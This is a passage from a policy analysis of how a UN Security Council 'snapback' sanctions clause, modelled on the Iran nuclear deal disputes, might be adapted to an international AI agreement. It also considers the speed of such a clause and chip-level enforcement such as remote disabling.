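China and Russia did not accept the result, arguing that the three European governments had not followed the nuclear agreement's procedure for settling disputes and had failed to keep their own commitments. A year later, Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on its agenda, according to Anadolu Agency. France replied that Resolution 1929, one of the old sanctions resolutions, was legally back in force, and that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this.

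An earlier dispute had shown that states could disagree about who was entitled to use the clause. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant and so had no right to use it, and the Council took no action.

The 2025 sanctions are in a stronger position because the three European governments had stayed in the agreement. They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, and the Associated Press describes them as still in effect. But governments have to enforce them, and two permanent members say the sanctions are not in force.

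The snapback also did not settle the practical arrangements. On 10 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council, China and Russia opposed an effort to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. The United States then said it would focus on finding a chair for the committee and updating the list of people and companies under sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency. The French ambassador said France would study how to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea.

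The snapback prevented a veto on the sanctions themselves, but China and Russia could still block later decisions that needed the Council's agreement, such as renewing the panel.

### What an AI snapback would require

For an AI agreement, the permanent members would have to accept most of the difficult provisions before anyone broke the rules. The Council would have to adopt the clause by an ordinary resolution, so any permanent member could veto it or privately tell the sponsors to leave it out.

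The Council only had to bring back earlier sanctions on Iran. There are no earlier AI sanctions, so members would need to agree in advance on which chips to restrict, where inspectors could go and which exemptions to allow, then suspend these measures as long as a country complied. They would probably also have to agree in advance that a serious breach would be a threat to the peace.

The agreement would have to give someone the power to start the process. If any party could start it, the United States and China would each have a way to bring sanctions on the other. If the agreement's Executive Council had to approve the request, as it does for a challenge inspection in MIRI's draft, either country could block it there. An independent technical body could instead make the finding that starts the process, but permanent members would then have to accept its conclusions on disputed evidence.

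Snapback would also need to be much faster. Iran's took 30 days, far longer than the 28-hour training run in the earlier example. A shorter period would leave less time to correct a mistake, but members could reduce that risk by starting with measures that are easy to reverse, such as pausing chip deliveries.

To avoid the problems that later arose over Iran, the resolution would also have to set up the committee, appoint a chair and name the experts in advance. The experts' mandate would have to last as long as the sanctions, without an annual vote. An expiry date for the whole arrangement would encourage a permanent member to wait for it to lapse. Russia's argument that Resolution 2231 has expired depends on such a date.

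China and Russia accepted the Iranian snapback, which threatened Iran with renewed sanctions. A clause that covered every party to an AI agreement would expose the permanent members themselves to sanctions, which is a much larger concession. They might agree to a clause that exempted them, but it would not cover the countries with the most advanced AI. Other states might still accept these unequal terms, as most did when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in return for something valuable, such as access to chips.

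#### Defaults outside the Council

An agreement could also make compliance a condition of using AI chips. In MIRI's draft, a country would have to switch off chips if the technical body could not confirm that their use was permitted. The body could also use mechanisms built into the chips that would let the Executive Council disable them remotely. A government that refused inspectors would then lose computing power without a Security Council vote.

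This could take effect within hours, and that speed would suit AI better than a resolution would. But it would work only on chips the technical body already knew about. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that owners could exploit. Governments would also hesitate to buy chips that a rival might help to switch off.

It also would not remove the veto altogether. To find undeclared chips, the technical body might need a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council has to approve by consensus. While the United States and China were the Executive Council's only members, either could refuse an inspection of its own territory, and the refusal would not appear in the Security Council's voting record.
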